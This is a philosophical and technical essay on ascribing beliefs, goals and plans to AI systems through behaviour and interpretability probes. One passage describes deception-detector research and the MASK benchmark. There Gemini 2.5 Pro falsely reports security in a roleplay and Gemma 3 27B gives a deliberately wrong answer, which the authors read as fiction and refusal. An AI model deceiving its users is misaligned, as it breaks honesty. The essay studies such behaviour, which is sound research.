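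The study did not include interventions, and the researchers left questions of cause to later work. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Spens and colleagues (2025) did intervene on the activity of GPT-2 models they had trained on grids. One model learned only to predict the steps of random walks, which have no destination, yet it developed a robust, map-like representation of space. So a map inside a model is evidence that the model keeps track of places, but not that it is trying to reach one.

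### Where the two assessments came apart

The researchers used the decoded map to test whether the agent's moves made sense given where it seemed to place itself and the goal. They worked out the best moves on both the decoded map and the real grid. Most of the agent's moves were good on both, but at every grid size more were good on the real grid. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of moves were good on the real grid and 90.1 per cent on the decoded map, while on the largest the two figures were almost equal. The real grid would therefore have been a better basis than the decoded map for predicting the agent's next move. The researchers suggest that part of the gap arose because the decoded map spread the agent and the goal over several squares each, and they had to pick one square for each.

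The map was more useful for explaining mistakes. On grids 11 squares wide, 74.2 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. On grids with few walls the figure was 88.4 per cent, although the agent made few mistakes there. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. In full mazes the figure was 37.4 per cent, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. Three of the four moves are wrong at any point in such a maze, so if the right move on the decoded map is one of those three, an agent that errs at random will choose it a third of the time.

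### How an inner state comes to be called a plan

The map probe and the plan decoder were trained on different kinds of labels. The researchers had drawn the grids, so they could label what each square held for the map probe without looking at what the agent did. When the decoded map matched the agent's mistakes, the match was new evidence, because the probe's labels contained no information about those mistakes.

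The plan decoder was trained on the moves the agent went on to make, so whatever inner information best matched those moves counted as the plan. If the agent had shuffled back and forth between two squares, the decoder's correct output would have been the same shuffling. We call the decoded sequence a plan because we had already described the walk as an attempt to reach the goal. Before the model reasoned, the decoder got the first move wrong about 60 per cent of the time. Each of these cases counted as a decoder error, and none could count as the agent planning one thing and doing another.

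This dependence is common and not always a serious problem. The Sokoban researchers also labelled their arrows by what the network later did, but they then edited the arrows, which gave them evidence that the labels alone could not. The grid-world study has no such evidence for its plans, so the decoded sequences cannot yet confirm that the agent plans. They do show that some of the information needed to predict the agent's walk is already present when it starts.

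### When beliefs and goals are both in doubt

Arghal and colleagues had told the agent its goal, which made its mistakes easier to interpret. Smith and colleagues call beliefs, desires and actions the intentional triad, and point out that we can often infer one from the other two. We can usually guess an animal's desires safely, such as feeding or fleeing, but a language model's beliefs and goals are often both uncertain, so its actions fit many combinations of the two.

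Even in a grid world, the agent's moves could be the same whether it wants the useless key for its own sake, believes there is a door somewhere, or takes the prompt's explanation of how keys work as a hint to collect one. The probes do not show which is true either, since the map probe had no category for a key and the plan decoder used only grids with a single goal.

Smith and colleagues wrote about deception detectors, methods meant to identify when a model is trying to mislead someone. To test a detector, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model was deceiving. Deceiving someone means trying to give them a false belief for some purpose, so labelling an example requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

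A benchmark called MASK puts a model in the role of a secret service agent who knows about a security incident. When the President asks whether everything is secure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that it is. The benchmark would count this as dishonest. But Gemini also describes its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, which suggests it took the prompt as an invitation to write fiction. After such prompts, telling the model it could stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. When the researchers told Gemini it was Qwen, a Chinese model, getting it to drop that claim was much harder. They think this prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

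A wrong answer can be equally ambiguous. In another test, a user says that the correct answer to a question about viruses will help him build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, but often added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Smith and colleagues think it was more probably trying to refuse while obeying the instruction to give one letter than trying to mislead him.

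If researchers train a probe on examples like these, it may learn to recognise roleplay or obedience, and a high score on more examples of the same kind will not reveal the error. Training a chosen belief into a model does not avoid the problem, because researchers would still have to find out whether the model had acquired it by asking it questions in different ways and watching how it acts. Smith and colleagues accept that claims about beliefs and goals are "ultimately grounded in behaviour", because these claims predict what a system would do in other circumstances.

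### Behaviour first

Friedman and Duede build a general argument on this point, and their reply about Plan B, which concerned a rhyme, was one instance of it. They say researchers commonly look for mental states in language models by choosing an inner state, listing the features of a belief or an intention, and checking whether the state has them. They object that a state can have every feature on the list and still not be a belief or an intention.

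Their main example is acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Someone who handles a gun as if it were loaded may be nearly certain that it is empty. An inner state of acceptance would guide action and fit with other states much as a belief would, so a researcher using a probe could easily mistake one for the other. We can tell them apart by varying the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence while acceptance responds to what is at stake. If the gun turns out to be a toy, the person handling it will stop being so careful, although her opinion about whether it was loaded has hardly changed.

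Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a 2017 article in which John Krakauer and colleagues criticised neuroscientists for concentrating on circuits. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather by itself. We have to see birds flying, and notice that they do it by flapping their wings, before we can ask what feathers contribute.

Another of Krakauer's cases involves fish that find their way in the dark by producing a weak electric field. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field so as not to jam the other's. Scientists had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. But when they watched the fish hunting, they realised that whole-body signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced signals that covered only a small part of the body. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering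 mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompt, the tools a model can use and how much of the conversation it retains. They also ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. By this standard, rotating the grid was a weak test of whether the GPT-OSS agent pursues its goal, and the locked door was a better one. They agree that passing a test in one setting does not show that a model will behave the same way in another. They also accept that research on inner workings is worth doing, but deny that it matters most.

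### When a label corrects the reading

Even if we start with behaviour, other evidence can later overrule it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot and cold, and later trusted the thermometer when the two disagreed. Similarly, in Friedman and Duede's own example, we learn what feathers are for by watching birds fly, and can then tell, before it tries, that a bird with clipped wings will not get off the ground.

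The decoded map similarly changed, on a small scale, the interpretation of moves that were hard to explain. Someone who saw only the agent's moves might take a wrong turn on a simple grid as a sign that it was not heading for the goal. The map often suggests that it was heading for the place where it took the goal to be. There was some reason to trust the probe, because it had located the goal on grids where the researchers knew the answer. This interpretation would be more convincing if the agent walked to the wrong place after researchers shifted the goal on its inner map.

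Evidence about how a system works can also show that we have given it too much credit. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) examines models that score well on pictures of mazes, which might suggest that they plan a route by looking. Their written reasoning shows that all of them first copied the maze into a grid of text and then tried out paths one by one. Given a maze with no way through, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 copied a 9-by-9 grid as 11 by 11, put walls in the wrong places, and reported a 14-step route that ran through real walls. Because we know the method, we can expect trouble when a maze is hard to copy, which we could not have predicted from the scores alone. Smith and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always faithfully record how a model reached its answer, but in this case the copying errors explain the wrong answer, so the model was apparently using what it wrote.

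A label can correct our reading of a new case only if it still means the same thing there. A map probe that works on grids of one size will probably work on other grids of that size. Smith and colleagues doubt that we can assume the same of deception detectors. A detector trained on simple tricks might recognise a calculated lie, but we cannot check this without clear examples of calculated lies. For deception, the behavioural work has to come first because it would supply those examples. The detector could then help with cases that behaviour alone cannot settle.

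### Sixteen questions and one number

We can also have reason to trust a belief ascription without evidence from inside the system. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as a single number between 0 and 1, inferred it from some of the model's answers, and tested whether it predicted the others.

The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case, every model answered sixteen questions, starting afresh each time. Three were about how likely the event was, and thirteen required a decision. One decision was open, for instance whether to screen the patient. The other twelve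 came with instructions that specified a minimum probability, how bad the two possible mistakes were relative to each other, or the terms of a bet.

These instructions came in three matching sets of four, phrased as bets, probabilities or costs. A bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is at least 1/(*r* + 1), so the four bets, with *r* equal to 2, 4, 9 and 19, correspond to minimum probabilities of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model that puts the patient's risk at 15 per cent should accept the last two bets, refuse the others, and make the same decisions in the other two sets. If a model followed its instructions perfectly, all twelve answers would depend only on which of five ranges its belief fell into. Reporting that range takes at most 2.3 bits, compared with up to twelve bits for twelve separate yes-or-no answers.

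Smolin and Wilder did not assume that the models were so consistent. For each decision, they fitted a rule that relates the log odds of answering yes to the belief *z*:

log odds of yes = *α* + *β* × ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with *β* > 0.

A stronger belief always makes yes more likely, and *α* and *β* determine where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. The restriction to simple rules matters because with complicated enough rules, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, however incoherent.

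They then inferred each belief from the three probability questions alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and did the reverse. For the most capable models, the inferred beliefs ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. Predictions for the best models remained accurate when the researchers fitted the rules without any data from the area in question, or without one of the three kinds of instruction. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one gave no detectable improvement. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

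In weaker models, different instructions with the same meaning led to different decisions. These models often needed a stronger belief to take a bet than to act when told the equivalent minimum probability. Smolin and Wilder think even these models can usefully be said to have beliefs, since their answers still rise and fall with one underlying number.

The belief also depends partly on the particular run. The researchers had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So probing a model like the grid-world agent before it reasons cannot reveal conclusions that it will reach only in some of its attempts.

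Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have shown that language models have beliefs, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have them. They do not look for an inner state that corresponds to the number, or try to settle whether a belief requires one. A machine that merely stored a consistent set of answers would pass the test. But they suggest that researchers can use results of this kind to decide what to look for inside a model. If a probe learned to recover a number inferred from sixteen answers, its label would still depend on behaviour, but on a much broader sample than a single reply.

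The test avoids the problem of two unknowns because most of the questions tell the model its goal, leaving only its beliefs to infer. It also covers single decisions, not multi-step plans. In a grid-world version, researchers could vary the distance to the useless key, use some grids to infer how far out of its way the agent will go for it, and predict the agent's detours on others. They could then tell the agent that the grid has no door. If it had been collecting the key in case there was one, the detours should stop.

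## How far a finding should change an ascription that predicts well

Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions from beliefs they had inferred, without looking inside the models. Suppose a plan ascription predicts a system's behaviour equally well, but researchers search the system's inner workings and find no sign of a plan. The forecasting question is whether this result should change what we expect the system to do in circumstances nobody has tried. The truth question is whether it could show that the ascription is false even if we already knew what the system would do in every possible circumstance.

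Someone who says that a chess network "isn't really planning, it has just learned some tricks" may mean that it will lose when the tricks stop working, or that playing by tricks wouldn't be planning even if the tricks always worked. People often confuse these two claims. We can test the first by setting up more positions, but playing more games wouldn't settle the second.

### What the mechanism adds once behaviour is fixed

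Let *D* be the system's full set of dispositions, that is, what it would do given any input whatever, and let *M* be a complete description of its mechanism. The instrumentalist's answer to the truth question is then

P(plan | *D*, *M*) = P(plan | *D*).

Once we know the system's dispositions, *D*, learning its mechanism, *M*, does not change the probability of the ascription. The real-patterns reading also implies this, because it takes a plan to be a pattern in what the system does and would do. Under psychologism the claim is false, because a mechanism that looks up every reply, as Blockhead does, could have the same *D* as one that works its replies out, but only the second would be intelligent. Representationalists also reject the claim, because one of two mechanisms with the same dispositions might contain a state with the plan's content while the other does not.

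In practice nobody knows *D*. Researchers have a record *O* of what the system has done so far, which leaves most of *D* open. The mechanism produces the dispositions, so learning about it tells us something about *D*, even for an instrumentalist:

P(plan | *O*, *M*) = Σ P(plan | *D*) × P(*D* | *O*, *M*),

where the sum runs over all the sets of dispositions the system might have. *M* appears only in the last term. An instrumentalist who looks inside a system and becomes less confident that it plans is therefore perfectly consistent, as long as the reason is that she now expects it to behave differently somewhere. Every position in this debate can answer yes to the forecasting question.

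McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give a mathematical version of the instrumentalist position in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist may ascribe beliefs and a goal to the system if its behaviour is the best way to reach that goal in the environment those beliefs describe. The system's mechanism plays no part in this. McGregor and his co-authors treat descriptions in terms of mechanism and descriptions in terms of goals as two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses.

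They also proved that every system has at least one permissible description of this kind, though it may be trivial. If we ascribe to a system a goal that will be met whatever it does, then anything it does is optimal. Dennett's lectern is the same kind of case. We therefore can't use the equation to decide which ascriptions are worth making, and still need the tests of useful prediction and compression.

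*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a system using only its behaviour. A device is described by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by what it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from observations such as an object's path through a small grid world. If a device and an agent would produce the same outputs for every input, every observation supports both equally, so their relative probabilities never change from the observer's initial values. If only one of the descriptions can be true, finding out which requires evidence other than behaviour.

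The scope of *D* also matters, as it did with the Sokoban network. If *D* includes what the system would do after every edit to its inner activity, it already contains most of what researchers learn from interventions. The equation is then much easier to accept, because *M* adds little.

### What a search is worth

Suppose "it looks ahead" has predicted a chess network's moves well, and we want to know how it will do in a new kind of position, where the usual rules of thumb suggest a losing move. Say we think it 60 per cent likely that the network uses lookahead. If it does, we expect it to find the right move in 90 per cent of the new positions. If it relies on rules of thumb, we expect 50 per cent. Writing *q* for the probability of lookahead, our forecast is

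0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.4*q*,

which is 0.74 when *q* is 0.6.

Researchers now look inside, using a method that detects lookahead in 80 per cent of the networks that have it and wrongly reports it in 20 per cent of those that don't. If they report lookahead, Bayes' rule gives

*q* = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86,

and the forecast rises to about 0.84. If they report nothing, *q* falls to about 0.27 and the forecast to 0.61.

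A more cautious method might detect lookahead only 30 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If researchers using it find nothing, the forecast falls only to 0.71, because they would probably have found nothing even if the network did look ahead. If they do find lookahead, the forecast rises further than with the more sensitive method, because the cautious one rarely raises a false alarm. The table compares these results with the effect of watching the network in one new position.

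| What we learn | Probability of lookahead | Forecast for the next new position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Sensitive method finds lookahead | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sensitive method finds nothing | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Cautious method finds lookahead | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Cautious method finds nothing | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Network succeeds in one new position | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Network fails in one new position | 0.23 | 0.59 |

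On these figures, a failed search with the sensitive method is slightly weaker evidence against lookahead than one wrong move, and a successful search is as strong evidence for it as between two and three right moves. So the more varied positions we have already tried, the less a search should change our estimates. After five successes in a row, the probability of lookahead is 0.97 and the forecast is 0.89, and a failed search with the sensitive method lowers the forecast only to 0.85. This assumes that each success is independent evidence, since five nearly identical positions would count for little more than one.

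The forecasts after the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is, have to average 0.74. So anyone who would become more confident if researchers found lookahead has to become at least slightly less confident if they don't find it. Someone who counts successful searches as support for a plan can't consistently dismiss all the failed ones on the grounds that the method is crude.

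The result also depends on whether lookahead makes a difference in the positions we care about. If we expected the network to succeed 90 per cent of the time with or without lookahead, no search for lookahead inside it would change the forecast. Lookahead also doesn't guarantee the right move. Leela, for example, retreated its queen when it could have forced mate.

### Forecasts from inside real networks

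The detection rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any particular large language model. Researchers can estimate how well an inner sign predicts behaviour by training many networks on the same task and seeing how each turns out. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with 270 small transformers, the kind of network on which current language models are based.

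The networks learned to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the correct training strings, the opening and closing brackets were equal in number and properly nested. In the incorrect strings, they were neither. A network could therefore score perfectly on these strings either by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different results for a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested, and the networks saw no strings like that in training.

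All 270 networks scored at least 99 per cent on the ordinary kinds of string. On the new kind, some counted brackets and others checked the nesting. A few single-layer networks used a cruder rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They did not follow this rule on ordinary strings, and it could not have been predicted from their high training scores.

Li and colleagues then used only a network's inner activity on ordinary strings to try to predict which rule it would follow. They looked for attention heads that pick out places where more brackets have closed than opened, which never happens in a nested string. Networks with such a head usually checked the nesting on the new strings. Knowing about these heads improved predictions based on a network's size and training settings.

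Li and colleagues next removed these patterns by making every head attend equally to all the earlier symbols. Some networks had heads that always attended to the places where the nesting broke down, and these networks got worse at rejecting strings that weren't nested. Many more had heads that switched their attention depending on how the string ended, but these networks got better at rejecting such strings. So the switching heads were a good sign that a network would check the nesting, although they hindered the checking. Li and colleagues compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to a person's tolerance of painkillers. They describe their aim as instrumentalist, citing Dennett among others, and count an inner structure as part of a good account of a network if it helps to predict the network's behavior.

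Removing the heads lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. A researcher who tested only those strings might well have concluded that the heads did nothing, and missed their large effects on new strings.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly after an irrelevant change. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two others, and the change replaces dollars with lira. Their most successful method takes the part of the model's activity on the new question that should carry the key intermediate result, and copies it into the model's runs on questions it is known to get right. If those runs then produce the answer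 the model gave to the new question, the model probably reached that answer in its usual way, and the answer is probably correct.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the price task with dollars, a probe on the model's activity at the end of the question scored 0.955 and the copying method scored 0.907. With lira, the probe fell to 0.627 and the copying method only to 0.856. Copying did best in eight of ten such changes across five tasks. They conclude that only features the model uses can be relied on to predict its behaviour in new conditions.

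The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues compared many networks that had learned the same task, and across such a group a head can regularly accompany a rule without helping to carry it out. Huang and colleagues were predicting one model's answers, question by question, and needed to know whether its usual mechanism was working each time. A forecaster with a single language model and no similar ones to compare it with is in much the same position as Huang and colleagues, so evidence about causes will usually be the safer guide. But it is not yet a very good guide. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current methods.

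### "Perfect internal access"

Better forecasts don't help settle whether an ascription is true, which is debated mainly among philosophers. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and consider two theories of what that takes. One is interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's. It holds that a system has these states if ascribing them is the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour, and that whether it has inner states of a certain kind is "not directly relevant". Inner states can still be relevant to what the system will do next.

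Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists. They argue that we have only limited behavioural evidence about language models but "perfect internal access" to them, so further research should make it more obvious whether the models have the states that representationalists require.

We can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers represent, as the Game of Life showed. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello purely from lists of moves. Probes can read the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) add that when researchers edited the activity to flip a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. But they say there is no evidence that it plays out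 sequences of future moves. So a representationalist has a fair case for saying that the model has beliefs about the board, but so far no case for saying that it has plans.

Behavioural evidence about models is also probably no scarcer than behavioural evidence about people. An experimenter can ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest the evidence is scarcer because a chatbot mostly just produces text, though they note that coding agents now break a large task into parts, test their work and change course when a plan fails.

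Goldstein and Levinstein's more serious worry is that a model's answers can change a great deal when a question is slightly reworded. This is evidence about the model's dispositions, and it suggests that the model may have no stable goals. They consider two replies: perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps one goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the answers, and the model often says things it doesn't believe. An interpretationist should accept a hidden goal only if it predicts the answers better than a list of separate habits would. A representationalist could look for the goal inside the model. But they concede that even on Fodor's view, it is unclear whether inner representations that do not guide behaviour stably across prompts can count as beliefs. So their representationalist also has to study behaviour, and even perfect access to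 the model's internals does not remove the difficulty. Friedman and Duede, who think behaviour should come first, make a similar reply about desires.

### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and much else. They start from everyday observations, such as that it answers our questions, and don't want their conclusion to wait for research on its inner workings. They also claim that detecting an inner representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a mental state.

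In one of their examples, someone asks Claude how many outcomes are possible when four people run a race that ends with exactly one tie, between two of them. There are six ways to pick the tied pair and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so the answer is 36. If Claude replies only "36", a sceptic may say that it hasn't reasoned, since it wrote no steps and we see only a lot of arithmetic inside it.

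Cappelen and Dever reply with an imaginary speaker whose brain contains a module that applies the rules of grammar exactly, though she hardly ever uses it to talk. She builds sentences with shortcuts, and at quiet moments the module checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. They hold that she follows the rules of grammar, even though a scientist who examined her brain while she was talking would find only the shortcuts. The corrections could even come from outside her head, from a linguist or a community of speakers. In the same way, they suggest, the steps of Claude's reasoning might be happening somewhere other than where researchers look.

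This assumes that the origin of the shortcuts determines what the speaker is doing when she uses them. That seems right for a standing rule. If she says "the keys is", she has made a mistake by the standards that shaped her speech. It is harder to identify a plan this way, because a plan belongs to a particular occasion. Leela's policy network has a history somewhat like the speaker's, since it learned from a search that looks ahead. But the search isn't running when the network plays alone, and the network didn't necessarily plan a sacrifice just because the search would have chosen one.

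The grammar example also does not address the forecasting question. Cappelen and Dever say that the corrections keep the speaker's sentences right "reliably and for the most part". A scientist who found the shortcuts would therefore have reason to expect mistakes in long or unusual sentences, which the module would get right.

Cappelen and Dever argue that inner evidence isn't sufficient, using the example of a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers work out which image excites one of its neurons most, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the researchers supplied the label, and that the image is only an arrangement of pixels unless something about the network makes it an image of a snout. Similarly, if a set of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought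 about Aristotle, it wouldn't follow that Argentina had anything to do with your thought.

This is a good objection to labelling a neuron only by the picture that activates it most, but researchers can test the label. Suppose a model wrongly writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers can check whether the inner state they have labelled "plural" is active, switch it to "singular", and see whether the verb changes. If it does, the label explains that mistake. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes similar evidence for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model answered a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". Stimulating the Argentina-shaped neurons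 would have no comparable effect if their shape were only a coincidence.

Cappelen and Dever allow that such findings might support conclusions about thought when combined with philosophical argument. Millière and Buckner agree that experiments alone don't settle what a state represents, since we also need an account of when the state would be mistaken. So the claim that such findings are insufficient on their own is true but modest. Evidence seldom has to be necessary or sufficient to be useful. In the worked example, a positive report from the sensitive method was neither, but it raised the probability of lookahead from 0.60 to 0.86.

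Cappelen and Dever's own view also commits them to an answer to the truth question. They say that answering a hard question correctly is normally a sign of having reasoned, but because the answer could have been memorised, the presumption holds only "absent countervailing evidence". Further questions will usually supply that evidence. If a fifth runner joins the race, the answer is 240, and a system that had memorised only the four-runner puzzle wouldn't have that answer. A system that had memorised the answer for every number of runners anyone could type would get every version right, but by their account it still wouldn't have reasoned. That makes P(reasoned | *D*, *M*) different from P(reasoned | *D*), so on this point they agree with Block.

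### Does an explanation need the right cause?

Someone who cares only about dispositions when predicting a system might still think that plans are supposed to explain what it does. If we say that a program put its queen on f3 because it was planning mate on f7, we seem to name a cause of the move. If no planning helped cause the move, the explanation is false, however good the predictions are. Two programs with identical dispositions could differ in whether planning helped cause their moves. Grzankowski relies on a version of this argument when he requires that the meaning of an inner state help explain what the system does.

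The distinction between predicting and explaining is standard. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe mechanistic explanations as showing how causes produce a regularity, whereas a descriptive model only states it. Knowing the causes has a practical advantage, because we can use them to change the behaviour. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that making AI systems safe requires this kind of understanding of how they work as a whole.

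In the networks that judged brackets, the more common kind of attention head predicted that a network would check the nesting, but it doesn't explain why the network did so. An engineer who strengthened those heads to make the checking more careful might well make it less careful.

A plan can explain a move without being an inner part of the system. We explain a broken glass by saying that it was fragile, and fragility is a fact about how the glass would respond to knocks, which many different materials could share, rather than a component of the glass. "It was playing for mate on f7" can explain the queen's move in the same way. If no pawn had guarded h5, the program would have put its queen there instead, and if the opponent had defended f7 again, it would have looked for something else. All of this is in *D*, so an instrumentalist can accept the explanation. A causal explanation doesn't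 have to go down to individual neurons either. Williams and colleagues hold that mechanisms exist at many levels, none of them uniquely correct, and that researchers should choose the level that suits their purpose.

The argument is stronger when *D* leaves a tie, as it may between Alice's two reasons for going to the office. But that tie is about why she acted on one occasion. An instrumentalist could admit that *M* helps to break it and still say that *D* settles which beliefs and plans she has.

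If an ascription must also predict the effects of editing the system, an instrumentalist has to care about causes too. An ascription that predicts well will then usually explain well, so less depends on whether it is also true. But we sometimes care how a result came about even when we could have predicted it perfectly. A chess player caught reading her moves from an endgame tablebase loses the game, even if she would have found every move herself.
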